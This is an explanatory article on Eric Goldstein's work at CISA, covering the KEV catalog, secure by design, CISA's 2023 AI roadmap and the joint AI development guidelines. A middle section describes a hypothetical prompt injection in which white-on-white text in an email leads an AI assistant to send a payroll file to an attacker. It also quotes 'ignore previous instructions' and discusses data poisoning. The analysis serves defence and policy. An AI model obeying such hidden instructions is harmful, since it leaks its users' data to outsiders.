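# Eric Goldstein on AI security and CISA's AI roadmap

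## Who is Eric Goldstein, and what was his job at CISA?

Eric Goldstein is an American cybersecurity policy specialist who led the cybersecurity division of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as executive assistant director for cybersecurity from February 2021 to June 2024. CISA is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure, the systems a country depends on, such as power, water, hospitals and finance. Private companies and local bodies run most of those systems.

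Goldstein's views on artificial intelligence matter largely because of when he held the job. When he arrived, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code on request) was a topic for specialists. By the time he left, ChatGPT had been public for a year and a half, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that gave CISA new tasks, and the agency had published its first AI plan, the November 2023 roadmap. Goldstein led the staff who would have to respond if an attacker used AI to break into a federal department, or if a power company installed an AI system with a security flaw. He also often spoke publicly for the agency, and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, described him as arguably "the leading operational voice of CISA".

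Lisa Einstein, not Goldstein, led CISA's AI efforts from 2023 as senior advisor, and she later became its first chief artificial intelligence officer. So an agency statement on AI from these years is poor evidence of Goldstein's own views unless it carries his name.

### Career

Goldstein studied at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and then at Georgetown University, where he earned degrees in public policy and law. According to his official CISA biography, *Eric Goldstein* (2023), he also practiced cybersecurity law at an international firm, did research at a federally funded center, and was a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. From 2013 to 2017 he worked at the National Protection and Programs Directorate, the office that later became CISA, where his roles included policy advisor on the resilience of federal networks and senior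 counselor to the under secretary. Before he returned to government, he was global head of cybersecurity policy, strategy and regulation at Goldman Sachs.

Goldstein returned two months after the government discovered one of the worst intrusions in its history. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in routine updates to SolarWinds software. Customers installed the updates because they trusted the supplier, so even those who ran their own networks carefully could have let the attackers in. The attackers got into nine federal agencies and many companies, and went unnoticed for months. Goldstein described the episode as "a call to action" in his testimony at the House Homeland Security Committee's *Securing the DotGov* (2022) hearing, and much of his work in office followed from it.

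Friedman (2024) reported on May 17, 2024, in *CISA cyber leader Goldstein to depart agency next month*, that Goldstein was leaving CISA. Burgan reported for the government technology site MeriTalk that Goldstein announced on June 30 that he had joined the bank Capital One, and that Jeff Greene took over his division. In the announcement, Goldstein wrote that his organization had "doubled in size" under him. He said he was proud of secure by design (the principle that a product's maker is responsible for its security from the first design onward) and of the work against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. He did not mention AI, but according to Aspen Digital's *Eric Goldstein*, his current job as managing vice president and head of cyber risk at Capital One includes AI risk. His known remarks on AI all date from his time in government.

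### What CISA can order and what it can only recommend

CISA's legal powers limited Goldstein mostly to advising AI developers. Those powers are easiest to see in ordinary software security, where CISA had a working system before generative AI became a concern.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a technology product that an attacker can use to get in. There are far too many for any organization to fix at once. When CISA wrote its guidance on the matter, the public database of known vulnerabilities held more than 160,000 entries, and attackers had used fewer than 4 percent of them. Of those they used, they were exploiting 42 percent on the day of disclosure and 75 percent within 28 days. Severity scores are an unreliable guide to which vulnerabilities are dangerous, since attackers often chain together several that each look minor.

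CISA responded in November 2021 with the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers have already used. *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that civilian federal agencies must obey, says that a listed flaw must have an identification number in the public numbering scheme, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in a real attack, and a clear remedy, usually an update from the vendor. The directive gave agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if its number dated from before 2021, and CISA could shorten those periods in a grave case.

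Suppose attackers find a flaw in a popular program for connecting to an office network from home, and use it to break into several hospitals. The maker releases a corrected version. A security company shows CISA its evidence of the attacks, and within 24 hours CISA adds the flaw to the catalog. Under the 2021 directive, the Department of Agriculture has two weeks to install the corrected version if it runs the program. If it cannot, it must take the program off its network or isolate it, because CISA grants no waivers. Hospitals can read the catalog entry online, but the directive does not bind them or the program's maker.

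The 2021 directive covered all software on federal information systems, so it would have covered an AI product that a department had installed. But the department would have had to act, not the AI developer that made the product. CISA could only advise private businesses, and CISA (2021) "strongly recommends" that they give priority to the flaws on the list.

Even inside government, the directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies had to report their progress on the catalog but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

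Goldstein nevertheless called the directive "an extraordinary success story" when Representative Jim Langevin asked him about it at the May 2022 hearing. He said CISA was tracking repairs to hundreds of thousands of vulnerable pieces of software and equipment across the civilian agencies, and had found that a small number of flaws accounted for most of what remained unfixed. He added that companies "big and small" had begun using the catalog to set their own priorities. He was assessing his own program, however, and gave no figures for how many companies did so. Still, this is how CISA usually influences firms it cannot command. It makes a rule for the government and hopes that others find it useful.

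Federal purchasing gives CISA a second, more forceful way to influence companies. FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal use, responded to a newer CISA directive by telling providers to adopt matching rules on vulnerabilities by December 7, 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). Cloud companies that want government customers must therefore meet obligations that CISA could not have imposed directly. Congress also made one exception to CISA's advisory role in 2022, when the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act required the agency to write rules requiring infrastructure companies to report serious attacks. CISA had not yet put those rules fully into effect when Goldstein left.

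The newer directive, BOD 26-04, replaced the 2021 order in June 2026. How quickly agencies must fix a flaw now depends on whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain if it succeeded. The directive shortened the deadline to as little as three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. One reason CISA (2026) gave was that attackers may use AI to exploit flaws even sooner after updates are released. The catalog that Goldstein's division built for ordinary software is therefore now part of the government's response to AI, though the directive still binds only federal agencies.

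### Where his views on AI are recorded

Goldstein has said little on record about AI security. The record consists of one relevant essay he co-wrote, a few remarks at conferences, a short exchange about AI at a congressional hearing on October 25, 2023, and a single line in his exit interview.

These sources differ as evidence of Goldstein's views. The essay is the most considered, since its authors had time to work out an argument, but outsiders can't tell which sentences are Goldstein's. The conference remarks are his own words, but reporters selected them and often had room for only a sentence or two. The hearing offers his unscripted answers in context, but an agency witness speaks for his employer, so it would be rash to treat those answers as private opinion. Goldstein opened his prepared statement in May 2022 by thanking the subcommittee for inviting him to testify "on behalf of" CISA.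 The roadmap is good evidence of CISA's policy while he was in office, but it names no individual author and is no evidence of his personal views.

His earlier appearances in Congress add little on AI. Neither his spoken nor his written statement mentions it at the May 17, 2022 hearing of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. He discussed tools that watch individual computers for signs of intrusion, "zero trust" (designing a network so that no user or device gets access merely by being inside it), and lists of the components in a piece of software. He also wrote, "There is no silver bullet or single technology that will secure our systems." That bears on later claims for AI as a defensive tool, but he was writing about federal networks in general, so the sentence is not good evidence of his view of AI.

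Goldstein appeared before the same subcommittee twice more that year. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' notice for *Mobilizing our Cyber Defenses* (2022) lists him as a witness at the April 6 hearing, on partnerships between government and industry. On September 15 he testified at the U.S. House of Representatives' *Building on Our Baseline* (2022) hearing about industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in plants and utilities. All three hearings preceded the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the subcommittee had much less reason to ask about AI. In December 2023 it examined CISA's part in carrying out the president's AI order, but it heard from an industry panel, according to Mitchell's *House Homeland panel hearing delves into AI contributions to industry cyber efforts* (2023).

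### The exit interview

In May 2024, a month before leaving the job, Goldstein discussed his tenure in the CyberScoop interview *Departing top CISA official reflects on nearly four years*. He named three areas of progress that made him "particularly proud", including the agency's knowledge of the risks it was supposed to reduce. A few years earlier, he said, "we couldn't credibly say that we had an understanding of risk" across government and the infrastructure sectors. He gave CyberSentry, a program in which CISA works with infrastructure operators to detect threats, as an example of what had changed.

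He also pointed to closer operational work with industry, especially through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's forum for working with companies on cyber defense. The collaborative had its critics, and Goldstein conceded that it was "emergent" and still had to mature. He sounded more confident about his third choice, the secure-by-design campaign to move responsibility for security from the users of technology to its makers. He said it had "shifted the perspective of the community" in a way that was producing lasting change.

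CyberScoop reported that he counted a focus on "secure development and deployment of artificial intelligence" among the important work the agency still had to complete. The wording is the reporter's paraphrase and includes no reasons, so it is only weak evidence of his views. He, or at least the reporter, listed the security of AI systems themselves, both when companies build them and when customers use them, but not the use of AI by attackers or defenders. He said far more about the incident-reporting law, which he expected to be "a game changer" because it would give the government its first broadly usable data on attacks.

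When asked for lessons, he talked about collaboration and about the people who design systems and decide where to invest. He also urged his colleagues to keep their "humility" about how well they could predict changes in technology and threats, and gave Russia's war in Ukraine as an example. CISA had spent months before and after the February 2022 invasion preparing American organizations for Russian cyberattacks. That May, he told the House subcommittee that the damaging attacks CISA had feared on the United States had not yet come.

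## Why did Goldstein want AI to be secure by design?

Goldstein wanted AI developers to build security into their products because he thought most customers could not add it afterwards. He had already made this argument about ordinary software, starting from the claim that technology companies keep selling insecure products because other people pay for most of the harm.

### Who pays for insecure software

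Goldstein made that claim with Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, in a February 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay. They wrote that the incentives for developing and selling technology "have eclipsed customer safety in importance," a passage Google (2023) quoted on its security blog. They argued that Americans had come to accept products with "dozens, hundreds, or even thousands of defects," and that the burden fell mostly on consumers and small organizations, which know the least about the threat and are least able to resist it. Easterly and Goldstein therefore described break-ins as "a symptom, rather than a cause" of vulnerable technology, according to excerpts in Energy Central's *Stop Passing the Buck on Cybersecurity*.

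Software licenses help keep the cost of security flaws with customers. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, has explained that nearly all big developers disclaim any warranty that their products are secure, so the user bears the loss when something goes wrong. If a flaw in a records system lets criminals lock a hospital out of its files, the hospital pays for the recovery and the canceled appointments, while the maker pays only to write an update. The maker may lose some sales, but few buyers can judge a product's security before buying it. Another month of security testing, by contrast, would have delayed the launch at the maker's own expense.

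Easterly and Goldstein wanted every chief executive and board to take responsibility for cybersecurity. Technology makers can also do some things far more cheaply than their customers can. Since 2021, Google has turned on two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, for hundreds of millions of people. Google wrote that the feature would have failed if it had only been offered as an option. Google's support for Easterly and Goldstein's essay carries some weight because their argument would put more costs on companies like Google. However, Google also recommended modern cloud systems, which it sells.

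### Patching in federal agencies and in school districts

On December 1, 2023, at an event run by ISC2, an association of cybersecurity professionals, Goldstein called "patch faster, fix faster" a "failed model," according to CyberScoop's *CISA’s Goldstein wants to ditch ‘patch faster, fix faster’ model*. He also accused technology providers of "systematic cost transference" because they choose how to design a product but leave their customers to patch it and deal with the attacks. He said a school district, water utility or small business was "fundamentally not going to repeatedly succeed over time" against the attackers. That same week, hackers linked to Iran had forced a Pennsylvania water facility to switch to manual operation.

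Goldstein asked makers to turn on strong login checks by default and give customers the security logs that show what happened on their systems. He also wanted them to write software in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent a common class of programming mistakes.

Yet five weeks earlier, on October 25, he had told Congress of substantial progress on patching. In his prepared statement for the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Evaluating Federal Cybersecurity Governance* (2024) hearing, he said civilian agencies had fixed more than 12 million KEV findings since November 2021, over 7 million of them in 2023. A finding is one instance of a flaw, so a single flaw can produce thousands. Agencies fixed 56,400 for Log4j, a widely used software component. The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent. Agencies' exposure through listed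 flaws that attackers could reach from the internet fell by 79 percent between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, even though CISA kept adding flaws to the catalog.

CISA's best numbers came from patching, which is odd if patching had failed as a model. But federal agencies had help that a school district lacks. CISA could order them to act, and it could see flaws across 102 agencies on a central dashboard without relying on each agency to report them. It scanned their internet-facing systems almost continuously and had placed tools for detecting intrusions in 52 agencies. Patching can work for organizations with that much money and supervision, but the figures are not evidence that a town with one IT employee could do the same. Goldstein's qualification at the ISC2 event, that the arrangement makes no sense "at least as applied to smaller organizations," is easier to defend than his phrase about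 a failed model.

The federal figures are also limited as evidence of safety, because CISA produced them itself and they count repairs, not prevented break-ins. Since the KEV catalog lists only flaws that attackers have already exploited, even a very fast repair comes too late for the first victims. And departments cannot repair some products themselves, such as software on a cloud company's servers. In the same statement, Goldstein cited recent intrusions into cloud-based email as a reason to hold federal vendors accountable and to press all technology providers to adopt secure-by-design practices.

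### From ordinary software to AI

CISA and its foreign partners had meanwhile turned the argument into principles for makers. Ten agencies signed the first version in April 2023, then a record for a CISA document, according to CISA, and an expanded version followed in October. The principles call for makers to take ownership of their customers' security, practice "radical transparency and accountability," and organize their leadership so that security is a top business priority. In a speech at Carnegie Mellon University, Easterly had explained transparency as disclosing safety problems and helping consumers understand them, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Lostri and Sherman later found considerable agreement on what "security by design" means, but less on the definition and usefulness of "security by default."

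In August 2023, Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical advisor at the agency, applied the idea to AI in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argued that "AI is a type of software system" and that its makers should start with the precautions other software makers already take. For example, a program that opens an AI model's files should guard against malicious code inside them. AI flaws should get identification numbers in the public scheme for vulnerabilities, and a product's list of components should include its models and training data.

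Lai and Spring thought AI engineers had skipped too many such steps and built up "technical debt," the extra work that shortcuts create later. They expected commercial pressure to make this worse. They conceded that some problems are specific to AI, such as altered images that cause a car's vision system to misread the road. But they thought those problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who can break into the server does not need to fool the model.

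Their post is not evidence of Goldstein's own thinking, but he made a related point at the winter summit of the Cyber Initiatives Group, held after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. He said that AI was developing at "breakneck speed" and that developers might "unlearn some of the lessons of the past few decades" about secure software. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, he rejected looser standards for AI and called for "a greater level of scrutiny, security, and control." He also warned that defenders could lose the advantage AI gave them if the AI systems were insecure. He seems to have expected AI to need extra precautions on top of the existing ones, though he did not specify them in his recorded remarks.

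### The joint guidelines

CISA and its British counterpart, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a fuller answer in their *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published on November 26, 2023, the same month that CISA's roadmap made secure design of AI one of its aims. Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries signed the guidelines, including the National Security Agency and the FBI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that contributed. The guidelines cover all machine learning, meaning software that finds patterns in data without a person writing out the rules. CISA (2023) stressed in its announcement that they are not limited to the most advanced models.

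The agencies hold the provider, the company that develops an AI system or puts its name on one, mainly responsible for users' security. Users usually cannot see enough of a system, or do not know enough about it, to judge its risks. The provider should therefore make the safest setting the default. Where it cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what they are accepting and how to use the product safely.

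The guidelines follow an AI system through four stages:

- **Secure design:** Developers work out how someone might attack the system before they build it. If the AI can change files or send data elsewhere, they restrict which actions it can take.
- **Secure development:** They record where the training data came from and keep track of each version of the model, so that they can return to a sound version after an attack.
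- **Secure deployment:** They release the system only after security tests, such as AI red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its flaws. They also publish a digital fingerprint of the model file, so that customers can check that nobody has altered it.
- **Secure operation and maintenance:** They watch what goes into the system and what comes out, and they test a major change to its data or instructions as carefully as a new version.

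Much of this would be familiar to any careful software company. The advice on restricting actions and tracking changes to training data matters more for AI, because a model's behavior depends on data as well as code.

### An assistant that reads email

Suppose a school district buys its staff an AI assistant that can summarize an inbox, search the district's files and send messages. An attacker emails the payroll manager and includes an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to find the latest salary file and send it to a given address. When the manager asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail, the software puts her request and the text of every email into a single prompt, the input to the model. The model cannot reliably distinguish the manager's words from the attacker's, so the assistant may send the file even though the manager has not clicked on anything suspicious.

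This is a prompt injection attack, and the district cannot fix the weakness by installing updates sooner. Most of the useful precautions are up to the assistant's maker. The maker could write ordinary code that blocks the assistant from searching files or sending mail while it processes messages from outside. It could also ship the assistant with sending turned off and, if the district turns it on, have the manager confirm each message. It should hire testers to send the assistant hostile emails before the launch. It should log every file the assistant opens and, as the joint guidelines recommend, give customers good logs at no extra charge. If the maker rents the model from another company, that company should tell the maker about the remaining risk, and the maker should warn the district.

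The district still has to decide whether the payroll office should use the assistant and which folders it may search. An employee or a contractor must check the logs, and someone must know how to disconnect the assistant if it starts sending files to strangers. But these are a few decisions about the district's own data, and a small organization has some hope of making them well. Under the model Goldstein criticized, the district would have had to discover the weakness and find a defense by itself.

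### Is AI really ordinary software?

Prompt injection is also the best test of Lai and Spring's claim, because it resembles an older flaw that programmers know how to prevent. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a box on a web page, and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can stop this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

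For that reason, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to give priority to their instructions, or by marking outside text so that the model is less likely to act on it. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" does little, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. David C advised buyers to be wary of any product whose seller promises to stop prompt injection altogether.

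That is a problem for a security system built around patches, such as the KEV catalog, which excludes flaws without a clear remedy. If a company issued an update that blocked one way of attacking its email assistant, that flaw could qualify for the catalog. But the underlying weakness in the model would remain, and the next attacker could try different wording.

Data poisoning raises a similar difficulty. An attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the finished model misbehaves, and there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The maker has to find the bad data and retrain the model, or go back to a version from before the attack. A digital fingerprint of the data would reveal changes made after the maker recorded the fingerprint, but not data that was already bad at that point. Record-keeping of the kind the joint guidelines recommend makes recovery easier, but the maker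 still has to notice the problem.

So Lai and Spring were right that AI products need ordinary security, but their order of priorities fits some products badly. They assumed that attackers would usually prefer a conventional flaw if they could find one. An attacker doesn't need such a flaw to target the school district's assistant, because its maker built it to take in emails from strangers. The weakness specific to AI could be the easiest way in, even if the maker has patched every other part of the product.

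If no update can remove a flaw, the original design matters even more, which supports Goldstein's argument that faster patching is not enough. David C's own remedy is to assume that an attacker may misdirect the model and to limit what the model can then do. He favors a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A school district would not let a stranger search its payroll files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to search them either. In the 2023 joint guidelines, the agencies gave developers a more general version of this advice, which was to restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger.

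The remedy makes an assistant less useful, however. An assistant that loses access to files whenever it reads outside mail cannot look up a document that a parent has asked for by email, and customers may be paying for that feature. David C accepted that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model. A maker that followed his advice would sometimes have to remove a popular feature while its competitors kept theirs.

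### Why would companies follow voluntary advice?

The joint guidelines did not change that calculation. An official statement in NCSC's *UK develops new global guidelines for AI security* called them a "historic agreement that developers must invest" in protecting customers, but they are voluntary. This is a serious objection on Goldstein's own terms, because if companies neglect security when others bear the harm, advice alone gives them little reason to stop.

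Easterly and Goldstein had compared software to cars in their essay. They wrote that the answer to dangerous cars was "government action to compel adoption of specific security measures with proven better outcomes." American carmakers must meet binding standards for things like tires and airbags. The national road safety agency estimated that federal standards saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. CISA had no comparable power to set binding standards for software companies.

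The Biden administration proposed a stronger remedy in its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, making software makers legally liable for some insecure products. Manufacturers' objections and worries about innovation had defeated that idea for decades, according to Lawfare. In a later Foreign Affairs essay written without Goldstein, Easterly complained that the United States still had no enforceable baseline for software security, which made unsafe design "a rational business choice." A Lawfare article was still urging liability during the Trump administration.

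CISA relied on persuasion in the meantime. It launched a secure-by-design pledge in May 2024 with 68 technology companies, and the number later rose to nearly 200, according to Urgent Communications' *CISA director*. That suggests companies saw some value in associating with the idea, but signing the pledge doesn't show that a company's products became safer.

Some in industry doubted that binding rules would do better. In *CISA Says We Need a New Cybersecurity Model*, the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, welcomed much of the 2023 essay but objected that there was "virtually no evidence" that existing cybersecurity regulation worked, let alone that it was worth the cost. The alliance preferred handbooks for company boards and cited research that predicted, but did not measure, 85 percent fewer incidents under chief executives who followed the handbooks' principles. The alliance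 was right to ask for measured results, but Goldstein had some. The 79 percent fall in exposed flaws came at agencies that were under a binding order to fix them. It doesn't show what similar rules would cost private companies, or whether they would work for AI, but it is better evidence for mandatory rules than CISA had for its voluntary advice.

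## What did CISA's AI roadmap promise, and what came of it?

CISA published its roadmap on November 14, 2023, as a plan for all its work on AI through 2024. The agency delivered much of the guidance it had promised. But it never settled how to judge whether that guidance made a hospital or a power company safer, and within a few years it lost many of the people who would have continued the work.

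### Where the roadmap came from

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order directed federal agencies to test AI systems and manage their risks, and it gave several tasks to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and to CISA, which is part of DHS. CISA released the roadmap two weeks later. In its notice, CISA described the plan as aligned with the order, but the plan also included work that CISA had chosen itself. This difference mattered later because a new president could cancel the order's tasks by revoking it, while CISA could continue the rest if it had the staff.

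The roadmap names no author, but Lisa Einstein led its development and implementation, according to her biographical page at Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. No public evidence shows that Goldstein wrote any of it, though several of the roadmap's promises depended on the federal networks his division defended.

He did say which parts of the executive order interested CISA most. At the Cyber Initiatives Group summit, he singled out three tasks, The Cipher Brief reported:

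- **Sector risk assessments:** CISA would work with the federal department responsible for each infrastructure sector, such as the Department of Energy for electricity, to assess the risks of AI there and give operators guidance.
- **AI to find flaws:** It would use AI to detect vulnerabilities in federal networks faster.
- **Red-teaming guidance:** It would advise on how to test AI systems by attacking them.

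All three tasks have counterparts in the roadmap. Goldstein did not mention the roadmap's plans for hiring or for policy meetings with other agencies. This may mean that he cared more about finding weaknesses, but a reporter's summary of one talk is weak evidence for that.

He had been discussing guidance for infrastructure operators before Biden signed the order. On October 17, he said that companies were already using AI and "want to know how to do it safely and securely," according to Mitchell (2023), in *CISA’s Goldstein highlights upcoming AI guidance for critical infrastructure*. He expected the coming DHS guidance to help them ask their AI vendors the right questions. Although the guidance was for customers, it could also support his view that makers should be responsible for security, since customers who ask hard questions before buying give makers a commercial reason to improve.

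### Three meanings of "AI security"

The phrase "AI security" has several meanings, and CISA (2023) addressed three of them in the roadmap. A power company could face all three at once. If it uses AI to spot intruders on its network, that is an application of AI for cybersecurity. If it also uses AI to forecast electricity demand, it must keep outsiders from tampering with the forecasts, which is the cybersecurity of AI-enabled systems. And if criminals use AI to write convincing emails to its control-room staff, that is what CISA called adversarial use of AI.

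Separating these meanings is useful because an organization can succeed at one and fail at another. The power company, for example, could buy an excellent tool for detecting intruders but leave the tool itself open to attack.

CISA was less careful with the word "assurance." Security specialists use it for confidence that a system enforces its security rules. AI researchers also use it for whether a system's results are accurate, fair, ethical and explainable. CISA acknowledged the difference but adopted both meanings, which made its promise to "assure AI systems" very broad. It is hard to tell, for example, whether CISA would have considered a chatbot assured if it protected its users' data perfectly but gave biased answers.

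### The five lines of effort

CISA divided its plan into five "lines of effort," each with several objectives and a proposed way to measure progress.

| Line of effort | A concrete promise | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work | Make an inventory of the agency's AI uses | More responsible uses of AI tools at CISA |
| Assure AI systems | Try out the disclosure process on an AI vulnerability | Greater adherence to CISA's guidance |
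| Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | Set up JCDC.AI to work with AI companies | Number of publications and engagements |
| Work with other agencies, other countries and the public | Write joint guidance on AI security | Proportion of AI documents produced with partners |
| Expand AI expertise in the workforce | Recruit interns, fellows and staff who know AI | More AI expertise at CISA |

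The inventory was meant to cover AI tools already in use and proposals for new ones, including plans to collect data for training models. CISA would use it to decide which projects to prioritize. The agency also promised rules for employees who used generative AI and a procedure for responding when one of its own AI systems caused harm.

To help agencies find out what AI they had, CISA turned to the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. It planned to check whether the tools that create and read these lists could handle AI software. If someone discovered malicious code in a popular AI model that anyone can download, a department with good lists could search them for every product that contains the model. Without them, it would have to ask each supplier, and the suppliers might not know.

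The trial disclosure was perhaps the most useful promise, because working through a real flaw would have shown CISA whether the existing disclosure process worked for AI and where it failed. Normally, a researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. But a researcher who tricks an AI email assistant into leaking files may not know whether to contact the company that sells the assistant or the one that trained the model, and it's possible that neither can fix the problem completely. CISA also planned to get AI flaws into the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public list, and to write red-teaming guidance with particular attention to open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse.

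JCDC.AI was to be a branch of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. AI companies would use it to share information with CISA about threats to their systems, and they might also plan with infrastructure operators for particular risks. For hiring, CISA pointed to a special federal recruitment system for cybersecurity workers but did not say how many people it hoped to recruit.

### How would CISA know whether it had worked?

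None of the five measures had a numerical target or a baseline. The measure for critical infrastructure was the weakest, since CISA could have doubled its publications while attacks on water utilities also doubled. Only the measure for assuring AI systems depended on what people outside the agency did, and CISA did not explain how it would know whether private companies followed its advice.

CISA called the roadmap's measures of effectiveness "notional," admitted that finding good ones was "challenging," and said it would define more specific ones in its annual operating plans. The attacks that good advice prevents are hard to count, and in late 2023 there were few recorded attacks on AI systems to use as a baseline.

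Still, Goldstein's division had already shown that CISA could measure more than its own activity, by tracking how long agencies left flaws unfixed after attackers were known to have exploited them. CISA could have set similar measures for AI, such as the share of federal AI products with a complete list of components, or how long AI companies took to respond to reports of flaws. It could have ordered agencies to supply the first figure, but would have had to ask the companies for the second.

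### What Congress and industry thought

The roadmap was well received at the House Committee on Homeland Security's December 12, 2023, hearing, *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The four witnesses were industry executives, and both parties' leaders on the cybersecurity subcommittee praised CISA for building on existing programs. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman, said that "at its core, AI is software." Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat, was pleased that CISA had not tried to "reinvent the wheel" and urged his colleagues to reject cuts to the agency's budget.

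Ian Swanson, who ran the AI security company Protect AI, thought the existing programs needed more adapting than that. He told the members they would probably refuse a slice of cake if nobody knew who had baked it or what was in it. He wanted a "machine learning bill of materials" that would list a model's data, algorithms and training as well as its code. Swanson had a commercial interest, since his company made software for producing such records. But his request addressed a real gap, because a buyer could not learn from an ordinary list of software components that a model had been trained on corrupted data.

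Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM mostly wanted CISA to carry out the plan it had. When Garbarino asked whether the agency had enough expertise to support red teaming of generative AI, she said that CISA, like everyone else, was looking for more. She added that "the hard part is remediation," because fixing a flaw in a model takes data scientists as well as security staff. This limits the value of red-teaming guidance, one of the tasks Goldstein had singled out, since a company may find a flaw that nobody there knows how to fix.

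The witnesses disagreed over how much CISA should build for itself. Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara, a data technology company, warned that manufacturers could face several layers of requirements. He opposed a separate CISA testbed, a controlled environment for trying out AI systems, because the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation were already responsible for creating testbeds. He also saw no need for CISA to write its own framework for assessing AI risk when the government's standards institute had one. Moore later argued in written answers that CISA was well placed to run a testbed because it understood the risks to critical infrastructure and could share what it learned. O'Neill's worry about duplication seems justified. He wanted CISA to advise the other agencies on what to test, which would have kept most of the benefit Moore described without another facility.

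Alex Stamos of the security company SentinelOne called CISA's first AI guidelines "smart" but more urgently wanted the agency to finish its system for reporting cyberattacks. He said criminals traded code and techniques freely, while lawyers often stopped the victims of an attack from talking to other companies. JCDC.AI was supposed to encourage companies to share information, but Garbarino said his committee still had unanswered questions about what the original collaborative did. When he asked Swanson how best to structure the AI version, Swanson described private meetings where his company already exchanged information with CISA, but did not propose a structure.

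### What CISA delivered

The joint guidelines on secure AI development appeared only 12 days after the roadmap, so CISA and its partners must have been working on them already. Two more pieces of guidance followed in April 2024, each led or published by another body. According to CISA's list of AI publications, the National Security Agency's AI security center produced *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organizations that run AI systems made by someone else, with CISA as one of its partners. DHS published safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure owners and operators, six months after Goldstein described them to Mitchell.

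JCDC.AI held its first exercise on June 13, 2024, in Goldstein's last month at CISA. CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes it as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on responding to AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented emergency and decide what each of them would do. JCDC.AI also produced a playbook explaining how AI companies and their customers can share security information with CISA. Sharing remained voluntary, so companies could still stay quiet when their lawyers advised it, which was the problem Stamos had described.

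CISA made progress on some of its other promises. It published a list of its own AI uses, completed a pilot on using AI to find vulnerabilities, and explained how AI red teaming fits into established methods for testing software. Einstein's promotion to chief AI officer gave one senior person responsibility for both the agency's use of AI and its work on AI risks.

CISA's lists of its AI work include no report on the trial disclosure or the check on component-listing tools. The agency may have done both without publishing the results, but then outsiders couldn't learn from them. CISA did well by the roadmap's own measure for critical infrastructure, the number of publications and engagements, but that measure doesn't show how many power companies or hospitals changed anything after reading the guidance.

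### After the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and by April CISA had marked every page of the roadmap "ARCHIVE." The plan only ran through 2024, so the label alone doesn't prove that the agency had abandoned the work. The loss of staff is stronger evidence, because the roadmap had promised to expand AI expertise. CISA lost about a third of its workforce after the start of 2025, and Einstein left that year, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The agency still had not replaced her in May 2026.

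The cuts also hurt cooperation with companies. An industry source told Axios that firms found it harder to know who at CISA to share threat information with. Another described the agency as "at the table, not in the game" in the government's response to new AI models that were good at hacking. Axios relied heavily on unnamed sources, and it noted that some experts had doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts.

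CISA began to rebuild in 2026. DiMolfetta's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026) reported that the agency was preparing to hire hundreds of people by June. It was also turning to "ruthless" prioritization as it took on new AI duties before the new staff arrived, according to PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (2026).

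Broader plans then replaced the roadmap. The White House released a national cyber strategy in March 2026, and on October 26 CISA published "CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail," a four-year strategy for protecting government networks and critical infrastructure, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). The strategy sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing the agency's capabilities and reporting progress, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This schedule is an improvement on the 2023 roadmap, which had no deadlines for its individual objectives.

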